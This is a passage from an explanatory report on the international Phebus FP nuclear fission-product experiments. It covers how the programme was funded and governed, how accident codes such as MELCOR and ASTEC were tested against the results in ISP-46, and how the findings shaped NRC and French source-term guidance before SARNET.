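The models meant to bridge these differences do not yet agree with each other. In a comparison during the third phase of BIP, every model calculated more airborne iodine when it included organic iodide from paint. The models differed widely in how fast iodine settled on surfaces and in which gas-phase reactions they included. Clément and colleagues had already found in 2007 that users of these codes chose very different values for absorption and release. They also asked how accurate the codes need to be, and whether an answer within a factor of ten would be enough.

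*Modeling of the decomposition of iodine oxides aerosols (IOx) in the containment* (Bosland and Leroy, 2025) is the most direct recent attempt to explain the Phebus data. Bosland and Leroy used EPICUR measurements to add the breakdown of iodine oxides to ASTEC, with rates that depend on temperature, humidity and dose rate, and applied the model to all four bundle tests. The new model matched the measured inorganic iodine gas in FPT3 more closely throughout the test. It also improved the results for FPT0 and FPT1 after the operators had washed the vessel floor and the gas had warmed up, and for FPT2 when the air became drier before the washing.

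For the first three tests, however, the improvement depends on how much iodine enters the vessel as gas. To improve the match before the washing, Bosland and Leroy needed about 10 per cent of the iodine to enter as gas in FPT1, and up to 30 per cent in FPT0 and FPT2. According to the NRC, the measured share in these tests was typically less than 5 per cent. Either the measurements missed a lot of gas, or the model still lacks a source inside the vessel and the extra gas compensates for it. If the model lacks a source, the same correction could give wrong results for a reactor building, where the paint, surface area and dose rate are different.

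## How IRSN and its partners ran and paid for Phebus

Phebus FP grew out of the reactor and team behind an earlier series of tests, Phebus-CSD, which was coming to an end in the late 1980s. In those tests the team had overheated bundles of short fuel rods around a control rod and tracked the moving material with a crude neutron imaging system. Jones and colleagues consider the series a success, but once it ended, the reactor and its engineers and analysts would need a new programme.

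Fission products were a natural next subject because the team already knew how to melt a bundle. With fuel from a power reactor in the bundle, and a circuit and a containment vessel connected to it, they could find out where the radioactivity went. Regulators had been looking for a realistic source term since Three Mile Island, but the planners had the reactor first and then looked for a problem that suited it. That may be part of the reason the programme consisted of a few very large tests, while many of the small experiments that could explain them came years later.

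The plan was expensive. The reactor needed an extensive overhaul so that it could run for several days at a time to produce iodine-131, and its building needed reinforcement against earthquakes. The team also needed a second building to house the caisson, new circuits and instruments, and a safety case for tests that would build up a large stock of fission products. Jones and colleagues single out money as the obstacle, and the French looked for partners to share the cost.

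### Who joined and on what terms

According to Clément and Zeyen, IPSN, as IRSN was then called, signed an agreement with the European Commission in 1988. EDF was the other founding partner. Organizations outside France helped fund the tests in return for access to the results. The JRC and bodies from Canada, the United States and Japan did so after examining the French plans. South Korea and Switzerland also contributed money and scientific work from the early years.

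The JRC took the leading role among the international partners and assigned some of its staff to the French technical and analytical teams. Roland Zeyen, who wrote the 2005 overview with IRSN's Bernard Clément, listed the JRC as his employer but gave an address at Cadarache and an IRSN e-mail account. These staff let the Commission follow the work directly instead of waiting for reports.

Bottomley, Clement and colleagues (2013), in *Annals of Nuclear Energy*, name all the partners in their introduction to a special issue on the programme:

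| Country | Partner | Kind of organization |
|---|---|---|
| France | IRSN | Technical support organization |
| France | EDF | Operator of nuclear power plants |
| European Union | European Commission, through the JRC | In-house science service |
| United States | NRC | Regulator |
| Canada | CANDU Owners Group | Association of operators of Canadian-designed reactors |
| Japan | JNES | State nuclear safety organization |
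| Japan | JAEA | Atomic energy research agency |
| South Korea | KAERI | Atomic energy research institute |
| Switzerland | ENSI | Regulator |
| Switzerland | Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI) | Research institute |

The list describes the partnership at its end. JNES and JAEA, for example, did not exist under those names until 2003 and 2005. The industry partners included EDF and the CANDU Owners Group, which belongs to reactor operators. Only two of the partners were regulators.

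One of those regulators, the NRC, hoped its funding would help it check the release figures it had published in 1995 and its accident code MELCOR. Lee and Powers describe these uses in *Use of PHEBUS-FP Results in the NRC R&D Programme on Severe Accidents*, written between the third and fourth tests. They were especially interested in the points where one model in MELCOR passes its results to the next. The NRC had few other ways to check those links, because a small experiment on one phenomenon cannot test them.

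The NRC was also prepared to wait for final results with an analysis of their uncertainty, and was reluctant to compare its codes with preliminary data. The final report on FPT0 appeared in 1998, ten years after the agreement that started the programme, so a partner with a licensing decision due in two or three years could not have used Phebus to make it.

The Commission's participation gave access to many organizations beyond the listed partners. According to Bottomley and colleagues, its sponsorship enabled the nuclear safety organizations of all the member states and many university laboratories to take part in discussing the tests and analysing the results. EU research funding had already supported some of their studies while the programme was being prepared. When Austria, Finland and Sweden joined the EU in 1995, institutes from all three joined the programme and helped with instruments,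 chemical analyses of samples and calculations.

Before the European Union's 2004 enlargement, IRSN signed separate agreements with organizations in Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Lithuania, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia. The agreements gave these organizations the programme's results and places in its scientific groups. Several of these countries ran Soviet-designed reactors and had good reason to improve their accident analysis. Each new participant also gave IRSN another group of analysts who might find an error or a better explanation.

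### Paying in work

Some partners also made in-kind contributions by running experiments. PSI, for example, studied whether silver iodide stays stable under radiation, because in the first Phebus tests silver had bound iodine in the sump and kept it out of the air. If radiation broke down the compound, the iodine could escape, and a few days of measurements in the Phebus vessel might not detect this.

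In Canada, researchers ran tests in support of Phebus at the Radioiodine Test Facility, which reproduces the chemistry of a containment on a smaller scale and without a melting bundle. The CANDU Owners Group issued the report on the sixth test in 1997. Clément and Zeyen credit the Canadian and Swiss work with making it possible to quantify and model how silver affects iodine in the sump.

In-kind contributions made good use of what the partners already had. PSI and the Canadian laboratory had the equipment and the iodine chemists, so IRSN did not have to build a facility for each question. The partners also gained expertise they could use at home, which a cash payment would not have given them. But contributed work is hard to price. An experiment that a laboratory had planned anyway costs it little extra, and may suit that laboratory's interests better than the programme's. In their published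 accounts of the programme, neither Clément and Zeyen nor Bottomley and colleagues explain how the Phebus partners converted experiments into a share of the costs.

### What the programme cost

IRSN's leaflet on the programme, the JRC's database entry and the introduction by Bottomley and colleagues all name the countries or organizations that took part, but none gives the total cost or any partner's share. They therefore don't show how much of the programme EDF paid for, or how much France saved by sharing the cost.

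If the Joint Research Centre (JRC) figure of about 80 people a year held for all 23 calendar years from 1988 to 2010, the programme took roughly 1,800 person-years, or nearly 370 for each of the five tests. The figure leaves out construction, fuel and reactor operation, unless the JRC counted the staff who did that work, and it probably leaves out most of the analysts abroad.

Belpomo and colleagues, writing for the CEA as the reactor's operator, say that costs rose because the CEA had to run two large facilities at once, the reactor and the adjacent laboratory that contained the caisson. Dismantling the used circuits also repeatedly contaminated the caisson, and the conditions for letting workers into it became stricter. Much of the extra cost therefore came during the two years of cleaning and rebuilding between tests. Belpomo and colleagues suggest that a test using mainly the reactor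 could be cost-effective because it would cover many fuel rods at once.

This resulted from following fission products all the way to the containment. Because of this experience, the CEA planned narrower experimental aims and simpler manual work in the caisson for a successor programme.

### Committees and circles

The contract with the Commission created a Technical Group and a Scientific Analysis Working Group, the second of which brought together the analysis. The Working Group recommended further work and plans for tests to a Steering Committee, according to *Phebus-FP Program* (2002), a letter from the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the NRC's chairman.

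The groups that did most of the explaining were not in the original plan. While the team was preparing FPT0, the JRC noticed that code developers, analysts and safety organizations across Europe wanted to take part. It therefore set up three Interpretation Circles, which anyone from the partner organizations could join voluntarily:

- The Bundle Interpretation Circle followed the fuel as it heated up, moved and released its fission products, as far as the top of the bundle.
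- The Circuit and Containment Interpretation Circle covered the flow of gas, the deposits in the pipes, and the steam and particles in the containment vessel.
- The Containment Chemistry Interpretation Circle dealt with what happened to iodine in the vessel's air, water and surfaces over several days.

Before each test, members of a circle predicted the results using the codes they knew best. Afterwards, they compared their predictions with the measurements, looked for explanations and recalculated. An analyst who already knows the result can adjust a model until it fits, as happened with the melting temperature of the fuel, but this is impossible in a calculation made beforehand. The violent oxidation in FPT0, for example, exposed a fault in the codes that all the members could see.

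The circuit circle had over 40 active members at its peak. They met every spring and autumn, usually alternating between Cadarache and the JRC's site at Petten in the Netherlands. National organizations paid for the work at first, and EU projects later covered part of the cost for some participants. These projects included PHEBEN, which compared codes with the Phebus results, and THENPHEBISP, a network built around an international code comparison on FPT1.

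IRSN's *Introduction au congrès d'information Phébus* describes the agenda of a general meeting held while the team was preparing FPT3. The first part covered progress on the test equipment and small experiments on boron carbide. The second part previewed new FPT2 data, to be presented more fully to the chemistry circle that afternoon, and included a talk by PSI on the lessons of the programme. IRSN thanked PSI for showing how the results served safety studies of real plants. Partners who had to justify their contributions at home presumably needed such examples.

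Relying on volunteers also had a drawback, because nobody could oblige them to continue when a problem became unrewarding. Six groups submitted circuit calculations for FPT0 and 13 for FPT1, but data on the pipes just above the bundle were so incomplete that analysts had to guess much of what entered the pipes. According to Jones and colleagues, by 2015 the circuit circle had received no new work on those pipes in FPT0 and FPT1 for several years, although the calculated deposits still did not match the measured ones.

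The division into circles also followed the layout of the facility rather than the research questions. For example, the amount of iodine gas in the vessel depends on when the control rod releases its cadmium, on reactions in the pipes and on the paint, and a different circle studied each of these. The circuit circle used measurements of the material entering its pipes where it could, so errors in the bundle calculations did not affect its work. This made each problem more manageable, but left the links between them, which interested the NRC most, to analysts who calculated the whole chain.

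### How the partners settled on six tests

The partners, including the JRC, helped decide what to test. They dropped some early ideas and kept a set of variations on one layout, using plentiful steam, scarce steam, air, and perhaps a different control rod. Keeping the same basic circuit saved design work and made the tests easier to compare.

Jones and colleagues attribute the number of tests to the budget and the reactor's expected lifetime. They acknowledge that six tests could not cover all the conditions of a core melt, but the planners thought six would be a good basis for checking codes.

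Some choices served several partners. FPT3, which used a boron carbide control rod, was relevant to EDF and to the NRC, which regulates many boiling water reactors. It was also relevant to the central and eastern European institutes that joined later, because some Soviet-designed reactors also use boron carbide. Lee and Powers expected the test to show how boron affects iodine in accidents at boiling water reactors. It is harder to establish who pressed for which test, and these shared interests do not prove that anyone traded one test for another.

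The final matrix also lacked the high burn-up fuel that *The Phebus fission products*, a conference abstract by French and JRC researchers from before the first test, had said the experiments would include. No test reached a burn-up of about 40 gigawatt-days per tonne, above which the NRC's release figures might not hold. The supply of fuel may well be the reason, since the short irradiated rods for the bundles all came from BR3.

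FPT4 departed furthest from the original concept. The team ran it before FPT2, which suggests that the numbering reflected the plan rather than a fixed running order. FPT4 had no circuit, so there were no pipes to dismantle afterwards, though this does not appear as a motive in any of the accounts.

### The test on air that never ran

Around 2000, Lee and Powers described FPT5 as a planned test of what happens when air reaches damaged fuel. They wanted to know whether the NRC's release figures should allow for more ruthenium and molybdenum, and whether MELCOR needed a model of air entering the coolant system after the melt breaks through the reactor vessel. Earlier Phebus tests had suggested that ruthenium moved more easily than expected.

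By May 2002 the test was no longer part of the programme. After meeting IRSN representatives, the NRC's advisory committee referred to five Phebus FP tests, four of which had taken place, and listed air among the subjects of a proposed follow-on called PHEBUS-2K. A second proposed programme, PHEBUS-LOCA, would study less severe accidents caused by a loss of coolant. The committee could not commit NRC money, but it was enthusiastic about both programmes. It expected them to yield important data "not otherwise obtainable" and warned that they would require a long-term commitment.

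IRSN then combined the two subjects in a proposal called STLOC, for "source term" and "loss of coolant". According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Summary Record of the Experts Meeting on the Proposed OECD-IRSN STLOC Project* (2004), experts met in Madrid in November 2003 to gauge member countries' interest in STLOC's loss-of-coolant tests. IRSN had planned to run the programme between 2007 and 2012.

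STLOC never started. At a conference in September 2005, Belpomo and colleagues reported that it was on hold for lack of international funding. The partners also preferred to see single-rod test results before deciding on a bundle for the loss-of-coolant part. Slides by Belpomo and colleagues from the same conference show that FPT5 had become "STLOC1" and been postponed to 2012.

The sources don't make clear what STLOC1 would have tested by then. In a lecture earlier that month, Clément and Zeyen connected its preparation with air. The CEA's slides list three fission product tests (on high burn-up fuel, fuel containing plutonium, and flooding a hot core with water) and two loss-of-coolant tests. The written paper covers the same subjects but lists only two fission product tests. Neither mentions air, so either the air test had already been dropped or one of the other tests would have included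 it.

Besides the problem of money, there was no clear immediate need for further integral tests, according to Belpomo and colleagues, although an international expert group was still examining the question. This was the view of the reactor's operator, which was also advertising the reactor for other uses, from studies of new materials to training, and so had no obvious reason to understate demand. By then, the first tests had also left many questions that another integral test was poorly suited to answer. The reactor has stood idle since 2010, according to IRSN (2017), and the CEA planned to apply for its final closure in 2017.

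The preparation did usefully settle which accident to study. Among the reactor accidents, the analysts gave priority to air entering after the melt has broken through the vessel, partly because IRSN expected its new risk studies to give a much lower probability for an accident in a reactor open for maintenance. Air entry is most dangerous when steam has already oxidised most of the cladding. The remaining fuel could then stay in place for some time while air oxidises it and releases ruthenium, some of it as a gas that might reach the containment.

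Air could also act on material that had settled in the pipes earlier. Calculations that assume chemical equilibrium predict that all the deposited iodine evaporates again. Phebus had shown that such calculations can be wrong about iodine in a cooling gas, and an integral test could have checked whether this prediction was wrong too.

### The Source Term Programme

IRSN, the CEA and EDF launched the International Source Term Programme to study questions raised by Phebus. Clément and Zeyen state that it was organized like Phebus FP. The Commission supported it, and European and other international partners discussed the new experiments in working groups that met twice a year. Analysts who had spent a decade trying to explain the Phebus results could therefore help design the tests meant to settle their disagreements.

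The partners chose research subjects from the unexplained results of Phebus, such as the iodine gas leaving the circuit, and from the priorities for severe accident research set by EURSAFE, an earlier EU project. The choice therefore did not depend only on which laboratory wanted the work.

The work was spread over IRSN's iodine facilities, the CEA's hot cells and Framatome ANP, making it much more dispersed than in Phebus. No single reactor had to be available, and a delay in one facility did not stop the others. Each experiment was also cheap enough for partners to commit to one without committing to a decade of them.

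The programme divided the subject of FPT5 among separate experiments. MOZART covered the reaction of cladding with air, and another experiment was to examine how gaseous ruthenium behaves under radiation in a containment. In VERDON, the CEA planned to heat irradiated fuel in air and send the released material through a tube with a falling temperature. Clément and Zeyen call this test "semi-integral" because it combined release from the fuel with transport through a pipe. It left out the bundle and the containment. Analysts would have to connect the parts with codes and assume that separate results can be added together, an assumption Phebus had been built to test.

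### Independence from the CEA and EDF

IPSN was part of the CEA until 2002, so for most of the programme the institute that assessed nuclear safety belonged to the organization that operated the reactor and helped develop nuclear power. IRSN's *Rapport annuel 2012* dates the separation to a law of May 2001 and a decree of February 2002, which made IRSN an autonomous public body under the ministries of defence, environment, industry, research and health. Four of the five Phebus tests had already taken place, so only FPT3 and the later analysis came under the new arrangement.

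The separation changed who governed the institute, but IRSN still depended on the CEA to operate Phebus and handle the test fuel. IRSN also assessed the safety of experimental facilities, and each new kind of experiment in Phebus needed the safety authorities' agreement. If IRSN's reviewers advised on those experiments, they were judging a facility that their colleagues needed for research. The regulator made the final decision, which limited the risk of bias but did not remove it.

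EDF helped to pay for experiments that IRSN would use to review the safety of EDF's own plants. Lower estimates of a release could spare EDF expensive changes to those plants. There are good reasons for an operator to pay. The risk comes from its reactors, it can supply irradiated fuel, as EDF did for FPT4, and its engineers are more likely to accept results they have helped to check. But this involvement also gives the operator a chance to influence what researchers study and how they present it.

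The results give little sign that EDF's money softened the conclusions. In the tests, the steam generator tube held back less material than codes had calculated and iodine gas persisted in the containment. IRSN also raised its estimates of organic iodine releases from EDF's larger plants. These are findings EDF would have had an obvious reason to suppress if it could. They cannot show whether a partner's preferences kept other experiments from being run, which would have been easier than suppressing results and harder to detect.

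The programme's structure provided some protection against distortion. The JRC, the NRC and the Swiss regulator had the same data as EDF, and none of them depended on French electricity sales. Dozens of analysts calculated the tests independently with different codes, so a distorted reading would probably have conflicted with other measurements. Sixteen external experts also helped review the papers in the 2013 special issue, working with a committee that included eight people from the programme. However, most people with full access to the data belonged to organizations that had paid for it or had an agreement with IRSN. Some of the analysis also stayed in internal reports and the minutes of the circles, where an outside critic could not easily find it.

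By 2012, IRSN had its own safeguards. A scientific council reviewed its work, a research policy committee had members from a broad range of society, and an ethics commission was completing a charter to protect the independence of IRSN's judgements. Phebus FP had run its last test in 2004 and ended in 2010, so the charter came too late to govern how IRSN dealt with EDF during the experiments.

IRSN's main funding also matters, because a body that depends on one customer can find it hard to give unwelcome advice. ASN's *Annual report 2024* puts IRSN's budget for that year at €307 million, of which €88.4 million paid for technical support to ASN, the regulator it advised. The government had to consult ASN on the part of the state subsidy meant for this support. This gave ASN a say in its adviser's funding, but more than two-thirds of the budget was for other work, including research.

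Neither Belpomo and colleagues nor the NRC's advisory committee objected to EDF's contribution. Belpomo and colleagues were concerned with rising costs and an idle reactor, while the committee praised Phebus as an outstanding example of international cooperation. Both had ties to the programme, Belpomo and colleagues as the reactor's operator and the committee as adviser to a paying partner, so their silence is weak evidence that the arrangement was sound.

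## How the results were tested against codes and used by regulators

Analysts cannot scale Phebus measurements up to a power plant, so the results reached regulators mainly through accident codes. In the broadest test of those codes, International Standard Problem 46 (ISP-46), 33 organizations simulated the second Phebus experiment, FPT1, and compared their calculations with the measurements.

### How a standard problem works

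The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency first published rules for such exercises in 1977. Under the agency's 2004 revision, *CSNI International Standard Problem Procedures*, a country proposes an experiment, and a specialist working group and then the agency's safety committee decide whether to adopt it. The host organization sends every participant the facility's dimensions and materials, the test conditions and a list of quantities to calculate. Participants run their codes and return the results in a fixed format. The host compares the results with each other and with the measurements, and participants then look for the causes of the differences.

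In a blind problem, participants see the measurements only after submitting their calculations, while in an open problem they can have them from the start. The agency recommends blind problems where possible. Nobody can fit a model to the result in a blind problem, as was also the case with the predictions made before each Phebus test.

ISP-46 was an open exercise (Clément and Haste, 2003, *First lessons from OECD/CSNI ISP-46*). A blind one was hardly possible, because FPT1 had taken place in 1996 and many of the likely participants had been discussing its results for years. Good agreement in ISP-46 is therefore weaker evidence for a code than a correct prediction would have been, while poor agreement is stronger evidence against one, because the code failed to reproduce results that the analysts already knew.

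The worldwide release of the FPT1 final report in September 2001 opened the exercise to organizations outside the Phebus partnership, including some from Croatia, Mexico and Turkey. The exercise took about two years. Writing the specification took four months, the participants' calculations took seven, and the coordinators needed another seven to analyse the results and draft their report. Participants could calculate the whole test or only one of its four parts: the bundle, the circuit, the steam and particles in the containment, and the iodine chemistry there. The coordinators could therefore compare detailed codes for a single stage with the simpler codes that cover a whole accident.

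### What the codes got right and wrong

Clément, Haste and colleagues (2003), in *Thematic network for a Phebus FPT-1 international standard problem (THENPHEBISP)*, report 47 base-case calculations and 21 best-estimate calculations with 15 different codes. Their findings for each part of the test were these:

| Part | Calculated well | Calculated poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Bundle | Temperatures, hydrogen, total release of volatile fission products | Timing of the volatile release; less volatile elements; silver, indium and cadmium from the control rod; tin |
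| Circuit | Total amount deposited | Where the deposits formed; how easily some elements evaporate |
| Containment | Heat and steam; how fast particles left the air | How much each process removed |
| Iodine chemistry | Little | Iodine gas from the circuit; organic iodine in the air |

Several calculated totals were right even though the details behind them were wrong. In the circuit, for example, errors above the bundle and in the steam generator offset each other, which might not happen in a plant.

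Iodine chemistry was the hardest part to model, and the accuracy of its predictions depended strongly on the calculated release and transport. A code that underestimates the silver leaving the control rod also predicts too little silver in the sump to bind iodine, and improving the chemistry model alone would not correct this error.

The codes calculated hydrogen and particles well, and these matter most in the first hours of an accident. Hydrogen can burn and threaten the containment, and particles carry most of the iodine and caesium. The codes were weakest on organic iodine, which matters more when operators vent the containment through a filter a day or more later. A regulator could therefore trust the same code for decisions about the first hours but not for decisions about venting.

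### What the analyst decides

ISP-46 had about three base-case calculations per code, so it also tested the people using the codes. The clearest example of their influence was their choice of the temperature at which fuel rods collapse. Participants could match the final state of the bundle well by choosing a suitable value. Clément and colleagues warn that such a value is unlikely to suit every plant study and recommend repeating plant calculations with different values.

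The choice of collapse temperature can change the course of a calculated accident. If fuel is heating up by half a degree a second, lowering that temperature from 2800 K to 2500 K brings the collapse forward by ten minutes. The rods then have less time to release fission products before they turn into a pool, which releases them much more slowly.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency asks participants in its standard problems to use a code's default values and user guidelines or explain why they did not. It also recommends at least one calculation using the method they would use for a real reactor. Without such a calculation, a standard problem would mainly show how well experts can fit a known test, and a regulator would learn little about how reliable an ordinary plant study is.

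The European Commission supported ISP-46 through the two-year THENPHEBISP network, which began in December 2001. The network also aimed to spread knowledge from Phebus beyond the partners, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. In PHEBEN2, the successor to the EU's PHEBEN project, partners first used detailed codes to understand the tests, then looked for strengths and weaknesses in the codes used for plants. According to CORDIS, the project was meant to produce guidelines for users and estimates of the uncertainty they should expect.

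Tóth, Bieliauskas and colleagues (2010) later compared seven codes, including ASTEC and MELCOR, on FPT2, the test in which steam ran short. They focused on differences between the codes and used only selected measurements. Agreement between codes is limited evidence of accuracy, because many of them contain similar models and can share the same errors.

### What the NRC confirmed in 2000

The NRC's research office summarised what it had learned from Phebus in three letters. The first two date from 2000 and 2007, and the third, RIL 1301, is probably from 2013, judging by its number. The office wanted to know whether Phebus supported its accident code, MELCOR, and the release table that Soffer and colleagues published in 1995 as NUREG-1465.

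By the time of the first letter, the NRC had already decided to let existing plants use the new release figures. The NRC's *Alternative Radiological Source Terms for Evaluating Design Basis Accidents at Nuclear Power Reactors* (2023) gives the history. The staff thought the 1962 assumptions still protected the public adequately, so they did not require existing plants to switch. But some operators might want to use the new figures to justify changes that would save money. A December 1999 rule allowed this, and in July 2000 the NRC issued Regulatory Guide 1.183, which explains how to do the calculations. The guide is not binding, so operators can propose other methods if they justify them.

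An operator could use the new figures to show, for example, that a containment valve could be allowed to take 5 seconds to close instead of 2.5, because the fuel does not release its radioactivity all at once. In a study of three representative reactors, the NRC found that the old assumptions generally gave results at least as severe as the new ones, so switching tended to give operators some room to relax requirements. If the new table had been wrong about iodine, some operators might have given up protection they needed.

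Thadani (2000), in *Use of Results from PHEBUS-FP Tests to Validate Severe Accident Codes*, wrote to the NRC's reactor licensing office on 21 August 2000, a month after the guide appeared. He was the agency's research director. Three of the six planned tests had taken place, and only FPT0 had a final report. Thadani concluded that Phebus had confirmed several features of the 1995 table:

- Fuel releases its fission products over time.
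- Most of the iodine reaches the containment as particles and a small share as gas. The table allows 5 per cent for gas, which Thadani thought might prove too cautious.
- Elements that hardly evaporate mostly stay in the fuel.
- Some material settles in the coolant system and evaporates again later.

He recommended no new regulatory action. Phebus therefore increased the NRC's confidence in a decision it had already made. The evidence at that point came from two very similar bundle tests and a debris test that had not been fully analysed.

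The evidence on ruthenium was less reassuring than the list suggests. Thadani reports that 2 to 6 per cent of the ruthenium left the fuel, more than analysts had anticipated. In the 1995 table, only 0.25 per cent of ruthenium's group reaches the containment while the core melts inside the vessel. The figures are not directly comparable, because some ruthenium settles in the pipes on the way. But the pipes would have to retain roughly 90 per cent of it to account for the difference, and the Phebus circuit retained far less than that of most elements. Thadani expected the FPT5 test to settle the matter, but it never took place.

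### What changed in MELCOR

Phebus led to a change in how MELCOR models fuel collapse. In version 1.8.3, a rod lost its shape as soon as its zirconium melted, at about 2100 K. The metal drained away, hydrogen production stopped there and the fuel turned to rubble, so the calculated core usually slumped too quickly. In version 1.8.4, the molten metal stays behind its oxide shell until 2400 K and the rods stand until 2800 K.

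The developers based this change on FPT0 and FPT1, but Thadani reports that it also greatly improved MELCOR's match with several earlier series of fuel-damage experiments. This is better evidence than a closer fit to Phebus alone, because the developers did not use the earlier experiments to derive the change. The new collapse temperature is still at the upper end of the range that analysts later estimated for Phebus, so MELCOR may now predict rod collapse too late.

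Further changes followed, which the developers first tried in version 1.8.5 and then included in 1.8.6. RIL 1301 gives their effects on the calculated release:

| Subject | Earlier assumption | After Phebus | Effect on the calculated release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core collapse | The core breaks down quickly | It breaks down more slowly in some accidents | Can raise the release of volatile elements |
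| Caesium | It leaves the fuel as hydroxide | It leaves as molybdate | Lowers the caesium reaching the containment, unless gas flows quickly through the pipes |
| Tellurium | Unreacted cladding traps much of it | Most of it escapes | Raises the release |
| Iodine in the containment | Gas can return only from the sump | Painted surfaces also release gas | Not yet known |

The total effect of the caesium change therefore depends on the accident. A slow leak at low flow responds differently from a large pipe break, so an analyst cannot correct an old MELCOR study by multiplying its result by a single factor.

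The behavior of iodine in the containment was still unresolved. The NRC had noted in its 2007 letter that gaseous iodine in Phebus did not behave quite as expected. At the time of RIL 1301, MELCOR still used a model based on much older Canadian tests, which did not include the full exchange of iodine between paint and air. The NRC was developing a detailed iodine model outside MELCOR to find out which processes MELCOR needed to include.

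In FPT3, which used a boron carbide control rod, about 80 per cent of the iodine reached the containment as gas. The NRC does not consider the test representative of a boiling water reactor, although the control blades in those reactors also contain boron carbide. The blades have enough stainless steel to dissolve all of the boron carbide before steam can reach it. The FPT3 rod had thinner steel, so some of its boron carbide reacted with steam. The NRC treats the test as a warning for new designs with unusual control materials. No Phebus test used an actual control blade to check the argument about steel.

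### Sump chemicals and clogged screens

Phebus also affected the question of whether plants should add chemicals to their emergency cooling water. After a pipe break, water collects in the sump, and pumps return it to the core through screens that catch debris. Many plants add chemicals to keep this water alkaline and the iodine dissolved, but NRC experiments had shown that the chemicals can react with dissolved insulation and form solids that clog the screens. If the chemicals did not reduce iodine gas, leaving them out might be safer.

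In 2000 Thadani argued that the Phebus results supported keeping the sump water alkaline. He reasoned that if caesium reached the sump as molybdate, untreated water would become more acidic than analysts had assumed and release more iodine. RIL 1301 reached nearly the opposite conclusion because changing the sump's acidity in the tests had no effect on the iodine gas in the air.

The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because silver had already bound the dissolved iodine in two of the tests, and this would not happen in every plant. The NRC noted that removing the chemicals could help with clogged screens but did not recommend it, because nobody had tested how debris behaves in untreated water. The NRC's 2026 draft guidance still lists sump acidity calculations among those an operator may have to repeat after changing the containment sprays.

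### The source term in current US guidance

In October 2023 the NRC replaced the release figures in Regulatory Guide 1.183 with ones based partly on a 2011 study by Sandia National Laboratories, which also covered fuel with higher burn-up. The original guide remains available to operators. In July 2026 the agency proposed another revision, *Alternative Radiological Source Terms for Evaluating Design-Basis Accidents at Nuclear Power Reactors*, and asked for public comments. The draft uses a 2023 Sandia study and is meant for fuel with burn-ups of up to 80 gigawatt-days per tonne.

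The table compares the draft's figures for a pressurised water reactor with those of 1995. For each element or group, it gives the share of the amount in the core that reaches the containment before the melt breaks through the reactor vessel.

| | 1995 table | 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| End of this period | 1.8 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Noble gases | 100% | 96% |
| Iodine group | 40% | 59% |
| Caesium group | 30% | 50% |
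| Tellurium group | 5% | 56% |
| Barium and strontium | 2% | 0.3% |
| Molybdenum | 0.25%, grouped with ruthenium | 15%, listed separately |
| Ruthenium group | 0.25% | 0.8% |

Several of these changes match what the NRC had learned from Phebus. In RIL 1301, the agency had proposed separating molybdenum from ruthenium, because molybdenum escapes far more easily, and concluded that cladding does not trap tellurium effectively. The fall in barium also fits the unexpectedly low barium releases in the Phebus tests.

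The caesium figure rose, although the change to molybdate would suggest a fall. The core now takes four hours to melt inside the vessel instead of 1.3, which gives the fuel more time to release caesium, and this probably outweighs the extra deposits in the pipes. But the two tables also differ in the fuel and accident sequences they cover, so comparing them cannot show how much of any change is due to Phebus. The Phebus tests also do not check the figures across the draft's whole range of fuel burnup. No test used fuel above 38 gigawatt-days per tonne, which is less than half the proposed limit. That is the highest published figure for FPT4, and the NRC's letters give 32 for the same test.

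For boiling water reactors, the draft gives separate figures for the containment air and the suppression pool, which holds water to condense steam in an accident. While the core melts inside the vessel, 65 per cent of the iodine ends up in the pool and 6 per cent in the air. For caesium, the shares are 31 and 0.6 per cent. Earlier versions of the guide did not let operators count the pool's filtering effect directly. The form of the iodine now matters more, because pools remove ordinary aerosols well but, according to RIL 1301, are less effective at removing very fine iodine oxide particles.

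The new figures are for licensing calculations that assume the containment stays intact and leaks only at its permitted rate. The NRC warns that they are not enough on their own to set the size of an emergency planning zone, which must also account for accidents in which the containment fails.

### France's filtered release

In France, IRSN used the Phebus results to revise its estimate of a delayed release through the venting filter, one of the reference releases for emergency planning. The new estimate for organic iodine was about the same as the old one for 900-megawatt plants, but two to three times higher for 1,300- and 1,400-megawatt plants.

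The difference between the plants may be partly due to their control rods. The larger plants use boron carbide as well as silver alloy, which leaves less silver to bind iodine in the sump. The buildings also differ in size and construction, which affects how much iodine their surfaces absorb and release.

The French filters retain hardly any organic iodine, so if the amount of it rises by a factor of two or three, its release to the environment rises by almost as much. The estimate also depended on the amount of iodine gas arriving from the coolant circuit, which was still poorly known.

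### Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the cores of three boiling water reactors melted over the following days. Many instruments failed, and radiation kept people away from the damaged cores, so analysts used accident codes to reconstruct what had happened. They entered the operators' records of water injection and venting, and compared the calculated pressures with the surviving measurements. From 2012 the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency coordinated an international comparison of these reconstructions, which used codes including MELCOR and ASTEC.

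The calculations indicated that most of the fuel in Unit 1 had melted and left the core. In 2015 researchers imaged the reactor with muons, cosmic-ray particles that pass through thick concrete but are partly stopped by dense fuel, and found no large mass of fuel in its original position. The codes' results agreed less well for Units 2 and 3, partly because nobody knew how much of the water from the fire engines had reached the reactors.

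Phebus helped test the parts of severe accident codes that calculate hydrogen production, the collapse of the rods and the release of fission products. It provided no data on suppression pools or on the melt's path through the vessel and into the concrete, all of which were important at Fukushima. The Fukushima accident is a weaker test of the codes than Phebus, because an analyst can often match a pressure record by changing the assumed water flow instead of correcting a faulty model.

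## How SARNET pooled Europe's severe accident research

SARNET started in April 2004, when European institutes still had many open questions about core-melt accidents and expected less national funding to answer them. Micaelli, Schwarz and colleagues (2003), in *SARNET*, described 52 organisations that were joining forces while "facing and anticipating budget reductions". Jean-Claude Micaelli of IRSN, the network's first coordinator, also said in Times Higher Education's *Severe nuclear accident network to upgrade accident prediction and prevention* (2004) that different organisations were doing a lot of similar research. Institutes already worked together on particular questions, but they had never had a network that covered the whole field.

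The European Commission supported SARNET through a network of excellence, a type of contract meant to get separate institutes to plan and interpret their research together, and to keep doing so after the funding ended. In the first phase, the common programme consisted of joint planning, analysis of results, an accident code, a database, courses and staff exchanges. The partners ran their experiments under national programmes or international ones such as Phebus FP. According to Albiol, Van Dorsselaere and colleagues in *SARNET* (2010), experiments became a direct part of the common work only in the second phase.

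### Two phases and their budgets

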